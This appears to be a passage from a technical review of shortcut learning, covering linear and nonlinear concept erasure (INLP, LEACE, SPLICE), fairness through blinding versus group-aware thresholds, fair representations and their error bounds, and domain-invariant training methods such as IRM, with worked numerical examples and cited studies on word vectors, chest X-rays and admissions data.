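Linear erasure settles for a more modest goal, which is to stop linear predictors from using the attribute. Because a linear predictor computes a weighted sum, it responds to the data along a single direction. Ravfogel and colleagues remove such directions repeatedly, in a procedure called iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Let w be its list of weights.
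2. Replace each representation x with x − w · (w·x)/(w·w), which removes everything the classifier responded to.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common value.

They applied this to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. At first, a linear classifier could separate male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%.

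The procedure can remove far more than the attribute. In the 95%/80% example, the first classifier puts all its weight on the shortcut, and the first round removes it. The next classifier can still predict the shortcut from the core feature with 77% accuracy, so the second round removes the core feature too, leaving no features. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe a version that trains each round's classifier on examples from a single class of the main task, which would preserve the core feature in this example.

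Many rounds of removal may also be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed only one direction, the difference between the two groups' averages. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

### What LEACE guarantees

The reason one direction can be enough is a theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). It states that these three conditions are equivalent:

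- No linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.
- The average representation is the same for every value of the attribute.
- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with the attribute.

Engineers normally train linear classifiers with convex losses. For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least as high as its loss on the group's average representation. If all groups have the same average representation, the predictor gives the same output for each average, so always predicting that output does at least as well. If the averages differ, a linear predictor can use the difference to lower its loss.

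Many edits satisfy these conditions, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, as measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original representation.

In a two-dimensional example, the shortcut S and the core feature C from the 95%/80% case each take the value +1 or −1. Each averages zero, and their covariance is 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. To erase S, the formula subtracts (S, 0.54 · S) from (S, C), which leaves (0, C − 0.54 · S).

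| Shortcut S | Core feature C | Share of examples | C − 0.54 · S |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 38.5% | +0.46 |
| +1 | −1 | 11.5% | −1.54 |
| −1 | +1 | 11.5% | +1.54 |
| −1 | −1 | 38.5% | −0.46 |

When the shortcut is +1, the remaining number averages 0.77 × 0.46 − 0.23 × 1.54, which is zero. It also averages zero when the shortcut is −1, so the theorem applies. A linear classifier trained to predict the label will use the sign of the remaining number, which is the sign of the core feature. It will be right 80% of the time, however common the shortcut is when the classifier is used.

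The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. A rule that guesses the shortcut is +1 whenever the remaining number is positive will be right 77% of the time. Training with a convex loss doesn't find this rule because the loss from its confident mistakes at ±1.54 cancels out the gain from its correct guesses.

On real representations, LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than repeated projection. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of null-space projection removed 360 and still left some of the information. In another test, they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which lowered the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession from 79.3% to 77.3%.

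### What a nonlinear predictor can recover

The table also shows how a nonlinear predictor can get around the guarantee. The shortcut is +1 exactly when the remaining number is +0.46 or −1.54, so a network that can learn this pattern can recover the shortcut perfectly and use the 95% rule again.

This happens with real data too. After the 35 rounds that brought linear accuracy on word vectors down to 49.3%, a small neural network still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy. He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, using representations from four large vision models. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how well an attacker could recover an erased attribute. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the attribute gets a higher score than a random one without it, and chance is 0.5. Linear attackers scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, slightly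 above chance because LEACE's guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit it. Small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

Linear erasure is therefore best suited to the representation just before a network's last layer, because that layer is usually linear. Later nonlinear steps can recover the erased information.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent all nonlinear prediction of an attribute without destroying other information, unless the method's designers know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the data could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and the method would have to break the encryption to find it.

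### Erasing less of what the task needs

If a shortcut is correlated with the label, the direction that LEACE removes usually contains some information about the label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which, like LEACE, makes the representation's covariance with the attribute zero, but also leaves its covariance with the task label unchanged.

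They also prove that this often makes no difference. If engineers retrain the last layer without penalizing large weights, all erasers that remove the same directions produce exactly the same predictions. The erased representations contain the same linear information in different arrangements, and retraining adjusts the weights to compensate for the difference. SPLICE can help only when engineers leave the last layer unchanged or penalize its weights.

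Large language models are one such case, since retraining their last layer is often impractical. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models unfinished sentences about people in various professions and measured the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". Each profession had one score for how male it is by stereotype (as with "plumber") and another for how male it is by definition (as with "waiter", unlike "waitress"). The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" rose with each extra point on either score.

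| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

A value of 1 means the score has no effect. Both methods nearly removed the effect of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the factual information. But on Llama 2 13B, SPLICE raised the definition figure from 20.2 to 33.2, so preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior stays the same.

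He and colleagues instead modify LEACE to remove only the directions that are correlated with the attribute among examples with the same label. In the two-dimensional example, their version turns (S, C) into (0.54 · C, C), which keeps the core feature and removes the shortcut completely.

They tested it on chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. The attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat pneumothorax and which classifiers are known to use as a shortcut. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. All results are AUROCs.

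| | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier, only X-rays without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Chest tube, among X-rays with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Erasing given the label hid the tube about as well as LEACE did, and it avoided about three quarters of the loss that LEACE caused for the linear classifier. The advantage was much smaller on CelebA, where the associations were mostly weak.

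The third row matters most for anyone who wants to remove a shortcut. In X-rays without a tube, the linear classifier has to detect the disease itself, which is the core feature, and both kinds of erasure made it worse at this. However, the researchers removed the shortcut to keep patients' treatment history private, not to improve these scores.

### How much can survive perfect erasure?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information a representation can keep if it contains none at all about the attribute. If I(Z;A) = 0, then

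I(Z;X) ≤ H(X | A)

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the attribute is known. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and that each belongs to only one attribute group. The paper also constructs an eraser that reaches this bound when the groups' distributions are the same apart from a relabeling of the inputs. The eraser matches up equally probable inputs from different groups and gives them the same output.

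In the 95%/80% example, H(X | A) is 0.78 bits, and a representation can keep all of them. The core feature agrees with the shortcut 77% of the time, whichever value the shortcut has, so a representation that records only whether the two features agree is independent of the shortcut and reaches the bound. But it is useless for the task, because both labels are equally likely whether or not the features agree. The bound limits how much information about the input is kept, and that information need not help predict the label.

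Recent nonlinear methods try to make a representation almost fully independent of the attribute being erased. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) use a measure of dependence based on whether any smooth function of the representation is correlated with any smooth function of the attribute. With suitable settings, its true value is zero only if the two are independent. Their method lowers this measure in small steps while keeping information about the task detectable. They found that erasure reduced task accuracy less on representations from more capable language models, which separate the attribute from other content more cleanly.

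In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce output that is independent of the attribute being erased. Together with it, they train a decoder to reconstruct the original representation from that output and the attribute. They prove that if the independence is complete and the reconstruction is perfect, the encoder has removed the attribute and kept everything else. Training on finite data doesn't guarantee either condition.

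The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else in the original representation. A shortcut breaks this assumption because it is correlated with the label, and therefore usually with the core feature. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that it is then impossible to erase the attribute completely and preserve everything else perfectly. In their simulations, small departures from independence caused only small losses, but a feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time is far from independent.

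### Where in the network is the shortcut?

Erasure would be simpler if a shortcut were confined to one layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a layer in four kinds of image network, each divided into six blocks. They trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the others on clean data, in which the shortcut didn't predict the label. They trained all the blocks at the same time, so each could adapt to its neighbors, and then measured how many of the extra errors caused by the shortcut remained on clean test images.

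No single block was responsible for all the extra errors caused by training on shortcut data. In one experiment, the shortcut was a clearly visible digit in the corner of each picture. Training one block on clean data and the other five on shortcut data removed at most 76% of the extra errors. Training one block on shortcut data and the other five on clean data produced at most 10% of them.

Training only the last layer on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors, depending on the dataset and the kind of network. This fits the finding by Izmailov and colleagues that retraining the last layer is often enough. Waterbirds networks made almost no extra errors when only the last layer was trained on shortcut data. So if engineers had a representation like the one clean data produces, they could safely train the last layer on biased data. Erasure is an attempt to produce such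 a representation without the clean data.

None of the earlier blocks is an obvious place to intervene. The networks detected the digit in the corner in fairly early blocks, but gender in CelebA mostly in the block just before the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that remedies aimed at particular layers have to be tailored to each dataset and type of network.

Engineers can also erase an attribute at every layer. Belrose and colleagues did this with parts of speech in several language models, working from the first layer to the last because each edit changes what the later layers receive. In the 2023 model LLaMA 7B, this raised the average prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser, which doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24. Both erasers removed all the linear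 information about parts of speech, so the older one's extra loss came from damage to other information the model needed.

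## Does hiding a protected attribute make decisions fairer?

Several of the erasure experiments above removed gender from a representation. Gender and race are protected attributes, meaning anti-discrimination law limits how employers, lenders and others may use them. Whether hiding such an attribute from a model makes its decisions fairer depends partly on the definition of fairness.

In fairness research, a group is usually everyone with the same value of the attribute A, whatever their label Y. If Ŷ is the model's decision, three common definitions are:

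- **Fairness through unawareness:** the model does not receive A as an input.
- **Demographic parity:** the model gives positive decisions at the same rate in every group, so P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1).
- **Equalized odds:** the rates are equal among people with the same true label, so P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=y) for both values of y.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A lender who could predict repayment perfectly would approve 60 and 30, which satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. The same is true of a less accurate lender who approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of the others, for totals of 56 and 38. When the groups' base rates (the share of each group with a positive label, here those who would repay) differ, the formula from He and colleagues implies that a model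 can satisfy both criteria only if it approves people who would repay and people who wouldn't at the same rate.

### The case for leaving it out

Unawareness guarantees that two applicants who differ only in the protected attribute get the same decision. This is what many people mean by equal treatment, and neither of the other definitions guarantees it.

If a classifier never receives gendered words such as "he" and "she", swapping them can't change its predictions. This guarantee can matter in practice. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained three kinds of classifier to predict people's occupations from online biographies. They then removed first names and swapped the gendered words, leaving everything else the same. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier.

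Unawareness is also easy to check, because an auditor needs only the list of inputs. Checking for demographic parity requires knowing everyone's group, and checking for equalized odds also requires knowing the true outcomes.

Designers also have a legal reason to leave the attribute out. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes two kinds of discrimination in US employment law. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic, or deliberately using a stand-in for it. Disparate impact means following a neutral-looking practice that does unjustified harm to a protected group. A model without the attribute avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment, while a model that uses race to correct a bias may lead to a lawsuit. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, points out that scholars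 who defend such corrections as affirmative action are assuming that the corrections discriminate against white people.

Blinding has worked well in some settings. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite orchestras, which hired a better mix of men and women once players auditioned behind a curtain. But the sound of a player's shoes can still reveal their gender, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask players to remove their shoes.

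### What the other inputs reveal

The shoes are a proxy, a remaining feature from which someone can recover the hidden attribute. A model may have thousands of proxies, including some that no person would notice.

Radiologists generally believe they can't identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays. For Black patients, the networks' AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two collections.

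The researchers then degraded the images. The last two rows of the table come from an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (2021) by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues. They measure how well a network could tell white patients from all others.

| What the network received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| X-rays of 160 by 160 pixels or more | above 0.95 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.96 |
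| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-rays with one of nine squares blacked out | 0.90–0.91 |
| One of the nine squares alone | 0.60–0.88 |

In another test, Gichoya and colleagues filtered out everything except fine texture. Radiologists couldn't tell that the filtered images were X-rays, but networks still predicted race well. They also write that one ninth of an image was usually almost as good as the whole for predicting race. That seems overstated, since only the three squares in the top row scored above 0.85.

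The researchers could not identify the proxy. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached at most 0.65. But when the training data had an equal distribution of diseases, the AUROC was only 0.75, so disease may matter more than the other checks suggest, unless the balanced dataset was too small. The finding also doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race poorly, and apparently did so through other patient characteristics.

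A network that can predict race doesn't necessarily use it in a diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, retrained only its last layer to predict race, and reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients. So the disease network had encoded race without being trained to, but the experiment didn't test whether its diagnoses depended on race. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making medical images race-blind may be impossible, and recommended checking each model's performance by race instead.

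In text, designers can at least delete the words that obviously reveal a protected attribute. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 biographies of people in 28 occupations. With no words deleted, their simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would make the imbalance worse.

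They then deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from every biography. The gaps between men and women shrank while accuracy stayed about the same, which makes this one of the better results for blinding. But large gaps remained in some occupations, and they still tended to favor whichever gender was already more common. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74.

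Scrubbing left some information about gender in the text. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, new classifiers identified the person's gender from it with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the occupation network gave "women" more weight after the pronouns were removed. Not every remaining clue is a stand-in for gender, since men and women in the same occupation may also have different specialties.

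Scrubbing only the training data would have been risky. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave unscrubbed biographies to the network trained on scrubbed ones, it put more weight on "she" than the network trained with pronouns did. The word was absent from its training biographies, but its word vectors came from ordinary text and already contained the word's associations.

Connections between people can also be proxies for a protected attribute. *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes a lender that links clients with similar payment habits and uses a neural network to combine each client's data with data from the clients they are linked to. People of the same gender tend to be linked, so their representations become more alike even if nobody records gender.

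### When the same evidence means different things

Proxies make blinding incomplete, but even complete blinding can hurt the people it is meant to protect, because the same evidence can mean different things in different groups.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a university that cares about fairness should still use the most accurate predictor it can build, with race as an input, and then pursue fairness in how it uses the predictions, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. In their college admissions data, including race improved both the predictions and diversity. According to Inside Higher Ed, the race-aware procedure admitted a more diverse class and fewer students who went on to earn low grades, because the same test score predicted different college grades for Black and white students.

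A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose one fifth of the applicants at every test score belong to a disadvantaged group, whose scores understate their ability:

| Test score | Majority students who would do well | Disadvantaged students who would do well | Blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| 620 | 58% | 78% | 62% |

A model blind to group membership ranks a majority student who scored 620 above a disadvantaged student who scored 600, although the disadvantaged student is more likely to do well (70% compared with 58%). Admitting the disadvantaged student instead makes the class stronger and more diverse.

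Good's theorem applies here because race is free information about what a score means. The theorem implies that using race will improve predictions, but not that any particular group will benefit. If the test overstated the disadvantaged group's prospects, a race-aware model would rank its members lower, and a university that wanted a diverse class would need a lower threshold for them.

Human recruiters may make a similar adjustment. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates a field experiment with anonymous résumés by the French public employment service. Participation was voluntary, and the experiment randomly assigned participating firms to receive résumés with or without names. The sample covered 598 job offers and 1,268 candidates, according to *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anonymes, en France*, a summary by the research network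 J-PAL. Firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the résumés were anonymous.

Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the firms that volunteered may have been unusually well disposed toward minority candidates. The other is that anonymity stops recruiters from discounting bad signals. A recruiter who knows that a candidate belongs to a minority may blame a gap in employment on hard circumstances rather than on the candidate, but can't do this without the name. The experiment is good evidence about firms that volunteer, but much weaker evidence about compulsory anonymity, which would also cover firms that use names to discriminate against minorities.

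### Parity by way of hair length

Some methods try to combine unawareness with demographic parity. They use the attribute during training to bring the groups' approval rates together, but don't give it to the finished model. Lipton and colleagues point out that such a model can change the rates only by using proxies, unless it approves everyone or nobody.

One study simulated a company that had always hired on experience alone. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, so the company had hired far more men. The women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A model trained by one of these methods hired women at 105% of the men's rate, partly by favoring long hair. It rejected several women with short hair and more than 12 years of experience, and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

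The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. Faculty had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only weakly (AUROC 0.59). Under the fairness method, 43 students who would otherwise have been admitted were rejected, including five women whose other features resembled those of the men.

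Lipton and colleagues proved that using a separate threshold for each group is at least as accurate as using a blind model that admits the same number of people from each group. Once a university has fixed those numbers, it is most accurate to admit the people in each group with the highest probability of a positive label, which amounts to setting a threshold for each group. A blind model can match that accuracy only by choosing the same people. If the other features reveal the attribute completely, a blind model can reconstruct it and apply separate thresholds anyway. It then formally satisfies unawareness while making the same decisions as a model that uses the attribute openly.

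On the admissions data, women were admitted at 78.3% of the men's rate with separate thresholds and 77.6% with the blind method, at equal accuracy. The blind method could not raise that figure further, but separate thresholds could equalize the rates while losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy. On census data about income, the blind method did not narrow the gap. Women's rate of positive predictions was 29% of men's with the blind method, 31% with an ordinary model, and 53% with separate thresholds that were as accurate as the blind method.

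Blind methods also give designers a reason to add features that predict the attribute but have nothing to do with the outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that such models may deepen the injustice they are supposed to correct because of the incentives they create once in use. Separate thresholds avoid this but use the attribute openly, which may be illegal. The research by Kleinberg and Lipton predates the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions.

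### Fair representations and their price

In 2013, Zemel and colleagues proposed another approach, called fair representations, which assigns each person to a cluster that doesn't reveal the person's group. If 20% of each group is in one cluster, a lender who approves that cluster approves 20% of each group.

More generally, if a representation Z is independent of A, so is anything computed from Z alone. For any decision rule h,

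P(h(Z)=1 | A=0) = P(h(Z)=1 | A=1)

so every later decision satisfies demographic parity, even if the person who makes it wants to discriminate. The guarantee fails if that person also uses other information about the applicants. If Z is independent of A only among people with the same label, the same argument gives equalized odds instead.

Designers often hide a protected attribute by training the representation against an adversary, but this hides the attribute only approximately. Zhang and colleagues instead use a bottleneck that penalizes information about the attribute and any detail irrelevant to the task. The representation must still keep a minimum amount of information about the label beyond what the attribute provides.

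Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that demographic parity has a minimum cost when base rates differ. Their proof has two steps:

1. In each group, the error rate is at least the difference between the share approved and the base rate. If 60 of 100 people would repay and the lender approves 45, it must have turned down at least 15 who would repay.
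2. Under demographic parity, the lender approves the same share r of both groups. If the base rates are p₀ and p₁, the two error rates must add up to at least |r − p₀| + |r − p₁|. This sum is never less than the distance between p₀ and p₁.

Therefore

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

In the loan example, the base rates are 60% and 30%, so the error rates must add up to at least 30%. The table shows what happens if the lender can predict repayment perfectly but has to approve the same share of each group.

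| Share approved | Errors in first group | Errors in second group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 70% |

At least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more. A low overall error rate can hide this. If the second group makes up 10% of applicants and the lender approves 60% of everyone, the overall error rate is 3%, but all the errors are in the second group.

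If parity only has to be approximate, and the approval rates may differ by 10 percentage points, the same argument lowers the minimum sum of the error rates to 20%. The bound also explains most of the loss of accuracy in the earlier 95%/80% example. There the base rates for the two values of the shortcut are 95% and 5%, so a classifier whose output is independent of the shortcut can be at most 55% accurate, however good its other features are.

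Equalized odds imposes no such minimum error, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. The bound also measures error against the recorded labels. If past discrimination lowered the second group's recorded base rate, some predictions counted as errors correct for that discrimination, which is a common argument for demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon also show that fair representations bring the groups' error rates closer together if the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups.

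Real methods may lose more accuracy than a given level of fairness requires. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) estimates the highest accuracy possible at each level of fairness on a given dataset, so designers can measure how far a method falls short. Most earlier studies only compared methods with one another.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

The bound applies to a single distribution, but hospitals often use models on patients unlike those in the training data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one hospital in Boston. They compared ordinary training with five other methods, including reweighting and adversarial removal of demographic information. They measured each model's fairness gap, the difference between groups in how often the model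 missed a disease or called a sick patient healthy.

Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases the paper highlights. Group DRO and adversarial removal worked on new patients from the same hospital. For example, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had rates of missed cases that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Both methods could close this gap while keeping overall AUROC about the same.

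But on the task of identifying healthy X-rays, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups. Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. This tradeoff is partly unavoidable, because an imperfect model can't both be calibrated in every group and satisfy equalized odds if base rates differ between groups.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another 3, the correlation was positive but weak. One model trained on X-rays from Stanford had almost no gap between men and women there, but in Boston its rate of wrongly calling patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage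 points for women and 0.8 for men.

Across 42 combinations of collection, disease and attribute, adversarial removal of demographic information still gave the smallest average gap at new sites of any tested strategy. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The evidence is weaker than the paper's p-values suggest. One is about 10⁻¹¹⁷, which is too small to come from 42 combinations, so the test probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the results as separate data.

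Later work confirms that models can still lose accuracy when they move between hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review that did not examine fairness, found that models lost up to 24% in specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) at outside sites.

Yang and colleagues also caution against removing every demographic influence. Sex directly affects breast cancer risk, for example, so a model that ignored it would discard medical information. In such cases they recommend matching the model's reliance on the attribute to its true causal effect, which designers have to know or estimate first.

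## Do domain-invariant features carry over to new domains?

Yang and colleagues trained most of their X-ray models on data from one hospital. With data from several, engineers can compare the hospitals. The signs of a disease should mean the same everywhere, while the link between a metal token and the diagnosis may change from one hospital to the next. In domain generalization, engineers train a model on several such sources, called environments or domains. They try to keep only the features that behave the same way in all of them, hoping these will also hold in an environment that supplied no training data. Nobody has to name or label the shortcut, but engineers must usually record which environment each example came from.

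### Two meanings of "alike"

Domain-adversarial training, described in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) by Ganin and colleagues, makes the environments look alike in the network's internal representation. The objective is the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, as in the adversarial training that hides gender, but here the adversary predicts the environment. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients that come back by −1. Each update that helps the adversary detect the environment therefore also pushes the encoder to make detection harder. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey, warns that the gradients can vanish, which leaves the encoder with little to learn from.

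Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), lets the environments look different. It requires the link between the representation and the label to be the same, so that one final classifier is the best possible in every environment. If Φ is the representation, w the classifier and Rₑ the average loss in environment e, the objective is

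minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w, Φ), where w must also minimize Rₑ(w, Φ) in each environment separately

This is hard to solve directly, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(1, Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w, Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero if an environment's loss would not fall when someone scaled the network's output slightly up or down.

The two methods can treat the same shortcut differently. Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal amounts of data, with equal numbers of healthy and sick patients. The core feature matches the label 80% of the time at both hospitals. The shortcut matches it 95% of the time at A and 75% at B.

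Half of the patients at each hospital have the shortcut, so the adversary cannot use it alone to identify the hospital. Domain-adversarial training therefore does not push the model to drop it, and it predicts the label better than the core feature does (85% on average, compared with 80%). IRM does penalize it. A score based on the shortcut and fitted to the combined data gives 85% confidence, which is too low for A and too high for B. Multiplying the score by 1.70 would minimize the loss at A, while the best factor at B is 0.63. For a score based on the core feature, the best factor is 1 at both hospitals.

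So domain-adversarial training discards features whose frequency differs between environments, while IRM discards features whose link to the label differs. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods of the first kind on Waterbirds, CelebA and colored digits. It attributes their poor results to the problem in this example, saying that they often align the background, gender or color instead of the core features. A variant that aligns the environments separately for each label would avoid the problem here, because among sick patients the shortcut is more common at A than at B.

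### When alignment creates errors

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that perfectly aligning features across domains can make a model fail at a solvable task. They studied domain adaptation, an easier problem in which engineers already have unlabeled examples from the new environment.

In their counterexample, each input is a single number. Inputs in the old environment lie between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 for those above −½. Inputs in the new environment lie between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 for those below 1½. A rule that predicts 1 for everything between −½ and 1½ is always right in both.

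Suppose the encoder adds 1 to the old inputs and subtracts 1 from the new ones. Both sets then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no adversary can tell them apart. But the label is 1 in the upper half of that range for the old environment and in the lower half for the new one. Any prediction at a given point is therefore wrong in exactly one environment. This means a classifier's two error rates add up to 100%, so one that is perfect on the old data is wrong on every new example.

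In this example, half of the labels are 1 in both environments. A separate problem arises when label frequencies differ, as they do when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another. For this case, Zhao and colleagues proved that

error in old environment + error in new environment ≥ ½ · (d(labels) − d(representations))²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two environments' distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound applies when the label distance is at least as large as the representation distance. Better alignment shrinks the representation distance and so raises the minimum error.

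If 60% of patients are sick at one hospital and 30% at the other, and the representations match perfectly, the formula gives a minimum of only 3.3%. The argument Zhao and Gordon made about fair representations raises the minimum to 30%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) stresses that no algorithm can avoid the bound.

Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training on pairs of digit collections with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the new collection rose within the first 10 iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the old one kept improving. The decline fits the theory but doesn't prove that label frequencies caused it.

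*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly argues that requiring full invariance is too strict when environments partly overlap, and gives examples in which ordinary training on the old data does better.

### Too few environments

IRM avoids the problem with label-free alignment, but it needs enough environments to expose every shortcut. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculated how many it needs in a model where the core features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the averages of d shortcut features, given the label, change between environments. They proved that if the input is a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only core features when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, IRM's best solution uses the shortcuts.

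Each extra training environment rules out some combinations of shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut's strength is how far its average shifts with the label, and two equally noisy shortcuts have strengths 2 and 1 at hospital A, and 1 and 2 at hospital B. Each shortcut's strength changes, but their sum has strength 3 at both hospitals, so it passes IRM's test. At a third hospital, where the strengths are 1 and −2, the sum has strength −1 and predicts the wrong diagnosis. If the training data had included that hospital, no combination of the two would have had the same strength at all three.

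Images can differ in far more ways than there are environments to compare. PACS, a standard dataset for these methods, has four styles of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), so a network tested on one style trains on only three. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that when there are few environments, a classifier that uses only shortcuts can satisfy IRM's requirement and, if the shortcuts are strong enough, beat the core-only classifier on the training environments.

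Deep networks can also meet the requirement while keeping the shortcut. In the example with 95% and 75%, a network that can tell the two hospitals apart can report 95% confidence at A and 75% at B. Both figures are correct, so rescaling would not help at either hospital, and the penalty is zero. This network is right 85% of the time. Telling hospitals apart may be easy, since Compton and colleagues' network could distinguish pairs of X-ray collections using a tiny patch of each image.

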